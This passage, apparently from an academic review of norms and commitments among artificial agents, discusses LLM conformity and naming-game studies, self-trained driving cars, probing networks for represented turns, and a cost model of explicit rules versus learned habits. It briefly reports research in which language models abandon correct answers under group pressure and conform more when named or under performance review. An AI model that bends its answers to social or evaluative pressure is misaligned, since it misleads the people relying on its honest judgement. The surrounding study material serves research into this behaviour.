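Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the only water source, but each would do so whatever the others did, so their behaviour fails the social-maintenance test. High-frequency trading fails the multiple-equilibria test because no market settled on a slower pace. Each firm loses money if its rivals are faster, so all of them race towards the same physical limit. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, settled on different prices across 1,000 simulated runs with identical parameters, and punished deviations with temporary price wars.

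One of Anagnou and Salge's two case studies is *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. A model receives a question that it can answer correctly alone, along with a list of other participants' answers. They all give the same wrong answer, and the model often switches to it. This switching is a regularity, but it isn't socially maintained, because the other participants are lines of text that can't respond.

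The model may nevertheless act as though it had something at stake. In another experiment that Anagnou and Salge cite, by Bito and colleagues (2026), models voted on questions with no correct answer. Five of six models conformed more when the ballot carried their name or when the vote would count in a performance review. Anagnou and Salge think the models picked this up from text by people who cared about their reputations, and call it an emulated regularity. Cars that learn to yield from recordings of human drivers may be in a similar position, since the drivers had to worry about being honked at or fined and the cars may never have faced either.

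### Twenty-four players and ten letters

The other case study is a naming game, which Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran with language models. In their standard set-up, 24 copies of a model played in random pairs, each choosing a letter from a list of ten. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, including both players' choices and its score. The prompt included an instruction to maximise the agent's own points, but no mention that it belonged to a population.

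Ashery and colleagues ran the game 40 times each with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 times with Llama 2. All four models developed shared conventions. With every model except Llama 2, a single letter had taken over by round 15 of play across the population. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues studied a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a bias. After a match they almost always repeated the letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. But by the third encounter, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

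The bias came from how the agents handled mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with probability 0.85. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q with probability only 0.45. Once M was slightly more common, agents were more likely to succeed with it, so they used it more.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared letter is a norm. The agents' behaviour converged, their choices affected one another's scores, and different runs ended with different letters, although the bias makes this last result weak. But Anagnou and Salge inferred social maintenance from the design of the game, since nobody had removed the payoffs after the agents settled on a letter. Removing them would be a useful test, because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so the agents might keep using the letter when matching no longer earned anything.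 Under Anagnou and Salge's rules, the letter would still count as a norm because the same community had once maintained it, though simple copying would explain its continued use just as well.

Ashery and colleagues ran a related test by adding agents that always played the letter the group had not settled on. The share of such agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Whether the other agents kept playing a letter therefore depended on what their partners did, but much more with some models than with others.

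Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled any known model in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models, which would be hard to explain by leaked knowledge alone.

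Whether a norm exists depends little on where the agents got the idea. People who move to a new country have usually read about its traffic rules, and those rules are still norms for them. The objection matters more for representation, since a model that can describe the game might be applying a rule it has read about. But Barrie and Törnberg practically asked the models to name a theory, and a model that recognises the game when asked may not use this knowledge when it plays.

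### The same habit in a larger town

The result can depend on the size of the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extracted the probability that a model would choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run with the models themselves. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew.

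Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold was two agents for one combination of model and words, and around ten thousand for another. Anagnou and Salge therefore classify the same kind of habit as a norm below the threshold and as a forced outcome above it.

Lewis's definition of convention requires only that another regularity would have served. In some of the large populations, the losing word met this requirement, because it would have been stable too if the agents had started out using it. Anagnou and Salge also require that populations starting from similar conditions sometimes reach the alternative.

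Their requirement of multiple equilibria suits the study of how customs come to differ, but seems too strict for commitments. Suppose drivers in every town learned not to run over pedestrians and enforced this on one another. The habit would fail the multiple-equilibria test because no town would have settled on the opposite, but drivers would still owe it to pedestrians. The social-maintenance test should count for more in deciding whether a commitment exists.

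The tests also don't identify a debtor or a creditor. To look for them, a researcher could have the main-road driver wave the side-road driver across. If bystanders who normally object to pushing in now stay quiet, the main-road driver evidently had the power to release the other driver. If they still object, they are probably enforcing a general rule that she can't waive.

### Testing the Tartu drivers

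To apply the regularity test to self-play drivers, a researcher first has to choose a regularity. "The car at the stop line waits" is unsuitable, because hiding the lines hardly changed which car yielded, and nobody has identified the cue that the Tartu cars use instead. The researcher would also have to discount agreement that arises simply because every car ran a copy of the same network.

The evidence that the cars have something at stake is better. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision penalty between 0 and 1 and included it in the network's input. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a penalty below 0.1, although such a car would be expected in only about 19% of pairs. Cars with low penalties evidently do less to avoid collisions.

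It is harder to say whether the yielding is socially maintained. Anagnou and Salge hold that multi-agent training can involve social maintenance, because each agent's actions change the others' rewards. But a Tartu car can't sound a horn or impose a fine. It can only punish a car that pushes in by hitting it, which harms both, and braking rewards the intruder. The cars might have learned the same habits from dodging objects that never react. Sisask and colleagues don't label objects as vehicles or pedestrians in the network's input, although the network could often infer this from their size and speed.

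Two experiments could test what the cars' yielding depends on. The network receives its collision penalty as an input, so Sisask and colleagues could rerun the 63 encounters without retraining, setting the penalty to zero instead of the maximum used in the original runs. If the cars then stopped yielding, the habit would depend on the penalty. To find out whether it also depends on other drivers' reactions, the researchers could train a new network among vehicles that follow fixed paths and never react, then compare its yielding with the original network's.

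The multiple-equilibria test requires training the system more than once. Sisask and colleagues checked adherence to traffic rules in a single trained network, so nobody knows whether another run would produce drivers that yield the other way round. Even if the yielding habit passed all three tests in the simulator, Anagnou and Salge would call it an emulated regularity once the car moved to a real street, because the drivers there would have had no part in maintaining it. It would remain one until those drivers could influence it.

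### Looking inside the agent

A group can have a norm even if its members represent almost nothing. Mormon crickets march in swarms, and those that stop get eaten by the others. Andrews and colleagues accept that this counts as a normative regularity on their definition. They distinguish five levels at which an agent's rule-following can operate, and each has a rough counterpart on the road:

| Level | What guides the behaviour | A car that waits |
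|---|---|---|
| Emergent regularity | Shared biology, with very little representation | A circuit brakes at red octagons |
| Implicit representation | Simple learning that stores and updates information about the regularity | Four numbers estimate the value of going and waiting |
| Non-propositional representation | A map or motor plan, with feelings that signal right and wrong | An internal map marks the junction as closed for now |
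| Propositional representation | Parts that combine into new rules | A stored rule relates any debtor to any creditor |
| Public language | Statements that others can discuss | The car radios the rule to a newcomer |

Model-free learning produces implicit representations on this scale, but what Singh calls an implicit commitment is one that no agent represents. Calling the Tartu cars' habit "implicit" therefore leaves it unclear whether the cars represent a commitment.

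To investigate whether a trained car represents whose turn it is, a researcher can hide a cue, as Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines. If the car's behaviour changes, it was using the cue, but the cue might have triggered braking directly, without the car representing whose turn it was.

She can also try to decode the turn from the network. At many junctions, she records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, h, and notes whose turn it was. She then fits a simple classifier, called a probe:

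P(this car's turn) = σ(w · h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe is right 95% of the time at junctions that weren't in its training data, the layer contains information about whose turn it is.

The network may not use this information, though. Suppose the rule is that the first car to arrive goes first. To avoid crashing, a network might estimate when each car will reach the junction. The probe can compute whose turn it is by subtracting one estimate from the other, even if nothing in the network ever compares them. The probe therefore shows only that the researcher can recover "whose turn it is", a label she chose, from information in the network.

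To find out whether the network uses the information, she has to change it. She can shift the activity in the direction that the probe associates with turns:

h′ = h − αw.

If the probe's score, w · h + b, was 3, the probe gave a 95% probability that it was this car's turn. Choosing α so that the score falls to −3 lowers the probability to 5%. If the car now waits when it would otherwise have gone, later parts of the network probably use something close to what the probe found. The car should still steer normally, and a shift of the same size in a random direction should not make it wait.

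Even then, the shift might have made the other car seem closer instead of changing whose turn it seemed to be. The researcher could check this while the other car stands still at its line, far enough away that going would be safe. A car that tracks only danger should go, whereas one that tracks turns should wait. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network might store turns in a form that this simple probe can't read.

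Sometimes a network's design is enough to show whether it can represent a commitment, and no probe is needed. The Tartu network in the 63 encounters receives only the current state of the road. Once two cars have stopped at a four-way stop, it can't determine from its input which arrived first. It also can't remember that another driver released it a few seconds earlier. Sisask and colleagues also trained a network with a memory, but didn't test whether it followed traffic rules.

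An agent that represents whose turn it is may still not represent a commitment, which has a particular creditor who can release the debtor. Testing the agent on new combinations of familiar rules could help to separate the two. Suppose a car has learned to wait at stop signs where nobody ever waves, and has learned what a wave means only at junctions without signs. It then meets a stop sign and a waving driver together for the first time. The car should go if the driver on the main road waves, but wait if the wave comes from a driver queuing behind it, who has no claim to give up. A car that goes whenever anyone waves would get the second case wrong. Getting both right, across many such combinations, would be good evidence that the car represents who owes what to whom, though a car could represent this and still make mistakes in acting on it.

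*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how training changes language models that play Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. The game would suit a direct test of commitments, because players promise one another support and then submit moves that keep or break those promises. A researcher could look inside a model for a record of whom it has promised to support, change that record from France to Austria while leaving the messages alone, and see whose army the model helps.

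## When explicit representation is worth its cost

A designer has to decide whether a car should have an explicit record of its commitments. A car that acts from a learned habit has no record to update or consult.

### Agents that learn to stop thinking

Singh conjectured that a group's commitments become implicit as its dealings become routine. *Learning To Be Thoughtless* (Epstein, 1999) presents a simple model in which something similar happens. Epstein noticed that he never considered driving on the left when he drove to work.

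In the model, 190 agents form a ring, and each drives either on the left (L) or on the right (R). Each agent also has a search radius r, meaning that it looks at the nearest r agents on either side of it. F(r) is the share of those neighbours that drive on the right. When an agent's turn comes to update, it does the following:

1. It compares F(r + 1) with F(r). If they differ by more than 0.05, it increases its radius by one.
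2. If they don't, it compares F(r − 1) with F(r). If these differ by 0.05 or less, it reduces its radius by one, down to a minimum of 1.
3. It adopts the side that most agents within its new radius drive on.

Epstein calls the agents "lazy statisticians". They collect more data if it would change the answer, and less if it wouldn't.

Suppose that a long stretch of L drivers meets a long stretch of R drivers, and consider the L driver one place in from the border:

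| Radius | Neighbours away from the border | Neighbours towards the border | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | 0 |
| 2 | L, L | L, R | 0.25 |
| 3 | L, L, L | L, R, R | 0.33 |
| 4 | L, L, L, L | L, R, R, R | 0.38 |

If this driver starts with a radius of 1, it expands the radius to 2 and then to 3. It stops at 3 because a radius of 4 would change the share by only 0.04, and it doesn't go back to 2 because that would change the share by 0.08. A driver deep inside the L stretch finds no R drivers at any nearby radius, so its radius falls to 1 and stays there.

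When Epstein started all the agents on the same side, with radii of up to 50, every radius shrank to 1. When he gave them random sides, the ring quickly settled into alternating stretches of L and R, and only agents near the borders kept larger radii. He then made every agent choose at random for ten rounds. A new pattern formed afterwards, and the agents that had switched sides soon had radii as small as before.

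The agents did not search as widely as possible even when everyone always chose at random. The 0.05 tolerance can explain this. If about half of an agent's neighbours drive on each side, widening the radius r by one changes the share by at most 1/(2r + 2), which is within this tolerance once r reaches 9.

The model supports the case for habits, since its agents stay coordinated with very little searching where a norm is settled and start searching more again where it isn't. But Epstein programmed the agents to search less when they could. Searching carries no penalty in the model, so it can't show how much the agents save by doing less of it. He also used a single random seed for all his runs. As a norm settles, the agents gather less evidence, but each still stores an L or an R. A car with an explicit rule could also stop checking whether other drivers still follow it.

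### What agents know without being told

Another argument against using explicit commitments concerns common knowledge, which the two drivers could not create by waving and nodding. Singh holds that a real system has only the common knowledge it started with, and Chandy and Misra proved that processes exchanging messages can neither gain nor lose common knowledge.

The proof starts from the premise that if a fact is common knowledge between cars A and B, each car knows that it is. Each car can therefore always tell, from its own history alone, whether the fact is common knowledge. Suppose something happens at A, such as the arrival of a message. B's history is unchanged, so the answer must be unchanged too. Likewise, nothing that happens at B can change the answer. Every event in the model happens at one car or the other, so whether the fact is common knowledge never changes.

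*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals who will win only if they attack together, but whose messenger the enemy may capture. No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. People can acquire common knowledge by witnessing an event together or by belonging to a community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means.

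The proof is a good argument for building in the standing rules of the road, but it doesn't extend to particular commitments. If common knowledge never changes, only facts that always hold can be common knowledge. These may include "Cars stop at stop signs," but not "This car owes that car passage," which becomes true when the cars meet and stops being true a few seconds later.

Explicit commitments also usually work without common knowledge. The generals need it because neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. A merchant who promises a delivery only needs the customer to receive the promise. A lost message only delays Dresner and Stone's cars. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that messages can create, including one that lets agents coordinate within a fixed period. A traffic authority could rely on something like this by announcing a new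 rule well before it takes effect.

### Releasing and passing on a commitment

Agents can negotiate over a commitment only if they can refer to it. For a car to give its slot at an intersection to an ambulance, the intersection manager has to identify the slot and its current holder. A habit of letting cars through at the right moment doesn't specify a slot that the manager could transfer.

However, agents can sometimes transfer a claim by handing over an object. On some single-track railways, only the driver carrying a section's token has the right to enter that section, so drivers don't need a list of who owes passage to whom. Chandy and Misra discuss five processes in a row that pass one token back and forth. When the middle process holds the token, it knows that its left neighbour knows that the leftmost process does not hold it. This follows from how the token moves, and no process needs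 to store it as a statement.

A token works well when every transfer has the same terms, but it can't be used to state a condition such as "you may go first unless the express is late". The case for writing terms down gets stronger as they vary more from one deal to the next.

### Commitments about things that are not there

Suppose a merchant promises in February to deliver a piano on 9 March. The merchant can't tell from the piano or the customer's empty living room that a delivery is due. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that such problems are "representation-hungry" because an agent has to deal with something absent, or with something abstract whose instances have little in common physically.

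A macaque that has groomed a high-ranking female can expect her support in a fight, so other macaques avoid fighting it long after the grooming is over. Clark and Toribio, who gave this example, thought a good explanation would probably have to mention some memory of the grooming and some representation of rank. They left open the possibility of other explanations, but said that robots which reacted to signals around them had not yet provided one.

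Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that the absence of a thing does not by itself show that an agent needs to represent it. They imagine someone who has always had to walk around a sideboard in her hallway. When somebody removes it, she keeps walking the same curve, perhaps without noticing the change. If she didn't need to represent the sideboard before, removing it can't have created that need. Similarly, a car can learn to slow down at a blind corner in case another vehicle is coming. It can't detect that vehicle, which may not exist, but the corner is a sufficient cue.

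Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, adds that the surroundings often contain information about absent things. He describes a first-time visitor who lands at Malpensa and finds her way to Milan's cathedral, 60 km away, using signs, maps and her phone. A van driver could similarly deliver the piano by following a label on the crate marked "9 March".

Facchin asks whether people need representations in their heads, and the label helps his case. It is less helpful to a designer who hopes to avoid the work of keeping explicit records, because the label is itself an explicit record. Somebody has to write it, and update it if the customer postpones. The blind corner is a better counterexample because nobody has to put anything there. Explicit representation seems most useful when the thing that matters is absent and nothing reliably present goes with it.

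### One-off promises and newcomers

An agent cannot form a habit of doing something it will do only once. The merchant may have delivered hundreds of pianos, but cannot practise delivering this one to this customer on 9 March. A general habit of dispatching whatever the order book lists works only because the book records the promise.

Even a one-off commitment doesn't always require a record of who owes what to whom. The merchant could book a van today and then forget the commitment. The booking would need a date and an address, but not a debtor or a creditor. This works unless the customer asks to postpone or sells the piano to a neighbour, because someone then has to find out what the van was booked for.

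Stating a rule explicitly can also help newcomers. The newcomer at the stop sign had to watch five drivers wait before it could infer the rule with confidence, whereas a message could have given it the rule at once. A message can also reach a car from another maker, which may be unable to run the first maker's network. But a maker can give its own new cars the habit by copying the network, without stating the rule.

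In Epstein's model, a newcomer that arrives where everyone drives on the same side can learn which side to use by looking at just two neighbours. At a border between areas with different conventions, those neighbours may disagree. Explicit rules should therefore help newcomers most where communities with different habits meet, such as at a national frontier or on a road shared by cars from several manufacturers.

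### When somebody has to judge a breach

Jones and Sergot (1995) argue in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* that designers need some form of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as soon as they have to make explicit the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. They say this applies to computer systems as well as to law, as they had already argued in a 1993 chapter that the paper quotes.

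Their main example is a library's regulations. Suppose that a library's database treats "every borrowed book is back by its due date" as a fact. On 2 March, a librarian tries to record that a book due on 1 March is still out. The database must either reject a true report or contain a contradiction. It can avoid both by storing two separate statements:

O(the book is back by 1 March)

not (the book is back by 1 March).

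Here O means "it ought to be the case that". The two statements are consistent, and together they show a breach. The library can then add a rule about what should happen next, such as a fine.

However, a system can react to a breach without drawing this distinction. A speed camera that photographs every car above 57 km/h only compares two numbers. The distinction matters when a driver contests the fine, perhaps because she was taking someone to hospital, and somebody has to ask what she ought to have done in those circumstances.

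A court can use a recording of the junction to judge whether a hard-wired car broke the traffic code, even if the car itself does not represent the code. So the need to judge breaches is a reason for someone to keep an explicit rule, but not necessarily for every agent to do so.

### Changing rules and conflicting commitments

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. The government could set a date for the change because it could state the rule. By contrast, when Epstein disrupted the driving habits of agents on a ring, they settled into another patchwork of left and right, with borders in different places.

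A habit can be enough even when circumstances change often. A traffic light changes who has priority every minute or so, but the habit of stopping on red still works because the light signals each change. An explicit rule is more useful when the meaning of the signals changes, or when a change comes with no signal that the agent has learned to recognise.

Commitments can also conflict. Singh describes a manager who can't fulfil the commitments of her role because one of her staff is her son. He notes that some of a role's commitments yield to those of another role, but others bind the agent until she gives up the role. To tell which kind she has, the manager must consider both roles and their terms.

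Designers can settle common conflicts between commitments in advance. A car that must both stay at the stop line and clear the way for an ambulance can have a built-in order of priority or learn one from practice. Stating both commitments explicitly doesn't resolve the conflict, because the car still needs a way to rank them. Explicit representation helps more when the conflict is new, because the agent can then consider what each party would lose, or ask a creditor to release it from a commitment.

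### The stop sign and the piano

The conditions apply very differently to waiting at a stop sign and delivering the piano:

| Condition | Waiting at a stop sign | Delivering a piano next month |
|---|---|---|
| Parties renegotiate or transfer it | Rarely, as when a driver waves another on | Often, as when the customer changes the date or address |
| It concerns something absent | No, the road and the other car are in view | Yes, the delivery date is weeks away |
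| It happens only once | No, drivers do it every day | Yes, though similar deliveries recur |
| Newcomers have to learn it | Yes, but they can learn it before they start driving | Yes, if a different courier takes over |
| Somebody may have to judge a breach | Mostly after a collision | Whenever the piano is late or damaged |
| The rules change quickly | No | The terms may differ for every customer |
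| It conflicts with others | Occasionally, as with an ambulance | Often, as when one van has two deliveries |

A car that only had to wait at stop signs could rely on habit, but a merchant needs an explicit record of her commitments. Her van driver can still steer and brake by habit on the way to the customer.

### A cost model

A simple calculation shows how the frequency of rule changes might affect the choice. The model and its numbers are purely illustrative. Let

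- L be the cost of relearning a habit after a rule change;
- r be the cost of reading the new rule;
- d be the extra cost of consulting the rule at each encounter;
- n be the number of encounters between one change and the next.

Between changes, a habit costs L, and an explicit rule costs r + dn. The explicit rule is cheaper when

r + dn < L, or n < (L − r)/d.

If L = 10,000, r = 10 and d = 0.05, in any consistent units, the threshold is (10,000 − 10)/0.05 = 199,800 encounters.

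| Encounters between changes | Cost of the habit | Cost of the explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.05 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,010 |
| 199,800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50,010 |

A car that meets ten stop signs a day would take about 55 years to reach the threshold, so on these numbers it should use the explicit rule. But a maker with 10,000 such cars can train one network and copy it to all of them. The fleet has 100,000 encounters a day and passes the threshold in two days, even if the maker also needs to process the new rule only once. If each car had to read the rule separately, reading alone would take 100,000 units of effort, ten times as much as relearning the habit. The choice between rule and habit can therefore depend more on whether the cars share what is learned than on how often the rule changes.

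The model leaves out errors in stating the rule. It also ignores the value of accountability, which an explicit rule provides by allowing others to check what an agent should have done. Let e be the average cost per encounter of the extra mistakes that a misstated rule causes, and a the average benefit of accountability. The threshold becomes

(L − r)/(d + e − a),

as long as d + e is greater than a. If the stated rule causes one extra mistake in every thousand encounters, and each mistake costs 100, then e is 0.1. With no benefit from accountability, the threshold falls to 66,600. If accountability is worth at least as much per encounter as d and e together, the explicit rule is cheaper however long it lasts. Habits cause mistakes too, so e can be negative.

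The costs may not be independent either. If a habit doesn't emerge through practice alone, as with the Tartu cars at stop lines, L includes much of the work of writing an explicit rule. While relearning, cars on real roads may also follow the old rule. A designer would have to count any resulting crashes in L, or keep the cars off the road until they had relearned.

### Rules for the unfamiliar, habits for the rest

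A car could keep an explicit rule but follow it by habit, returning to the rule in unfamiliar situations. Villatoro and colleagues' agents did something similar with the norms they internalised.

The designer has to decide when the car should switch from consulting a new rule to relying on a habit, usually without knowing when the rule will change again. Computer scientists call this kind of choice the ski-rental problem, after a skier who doesn't know how many more times she will ski and must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. A safe strategy for the skier is to rent until she has spent the price of a pair, and then buy.

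With the same numbers, the car would consult the rule for 200,000 encounters, at a total cost of 10,000, and then spend another 10,000 learning the habit. If the rule changes before then, the car won't have learned a habit it can't use. If the rule never changes, the car spends 20,010 in total, about twice what it would have cost to learn the habit at the start. The strategy never does worse than that. Training the habit on the car's own record of following the rule might cost less than learning by trial and error.

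Returning to the rule at the right time is harder. Mellema and colleagues note that when something obstructs a habit, a person has to deliberate again about how to reach the goal. They also report that information about a habit's bad effects does not by itself change the habit, because the behaviour is no longer tied to its original goal. A car with separate components for rules and habits could have the same fault. A message that main-road cars must now wait might update the stored rule without changing the trained network's behaviour.

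Obstruction doesn't catch every outdated habit. Nothing stops the woman in the hallway from walking her pointless curve. If the council removes a stop sign, nothing stops a car that has memorised the junction from continuing to wait there. The designer therefore needs several ways of bringing the rule back into use:

- A message announcing a rule change suspends the habit until the car has relearned it.
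- The car consults the rule when the scene differs from its training, or when other drivers sound their horns.
- The car checks its habit against the rule at one encounter in a hundred, chosen at random.

Over a million encounters, the random checks would add an overhead of 500, compared with 50,000 for consulting the rule every time. If a rule change made the habit wrong at every encounter, a check would reveal this after 100 encounters on average. That delay might be acceptable if the car waits where it no longer has to, but not if it drives into the path of others. Checks will also miss situations that are both rare and dangerous, so the car still has to recognise unfamiliar scenes, but a network can produce high-confidence outputs for a scene unlike any in its training data.

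### Comparing the three designs

None of the experiments described so far compares a habit, an explicit rule and a mixture of the two on the same task. Researchers could compare them using three cars with the same sensors, map and computing budget. The first would use only a trained network, the second would check a stored rule at every junction, and the third would use the mixed design. Each would drive among simulated cars that already follow the rule in force.

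The researchers would reverse the right of way after every 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 encounters. In half the runs they would announce each change, and in the other half the cars would have to find out from how others behaved. They would also include some rare events:

- A driver with priority waves the car across.
- An ambulance comes up behind the car while it is waiting.
- A car from another maker arrives with the opposite habit.

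For each design, researchers would measure collisions, delays, computing time and the number of encounters before the car followed a new rule. They should also use an outside program to determine from the available records who was at fault in each collision, because accountability is one of the main benefits of an explicit rule. Each design would again need several training runs.

A fourth car would have the mixed design but be unable to return to the rule once it had formed a habit. If it did as well as the car with the full mixed design, the ability to return to the rule would not be worth including for this task.

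The researchers could measure L, r and d for each car instead of assuming them, then use the cost model to predict how often the rule must change before consulting it becomes more efficient than relearning. The announced changes would test that prediction fairly. With unannounced changes, the explicit rule might have no advantage, because a car that keeps consulting an outdated rule does no better than one with an outdated habit.
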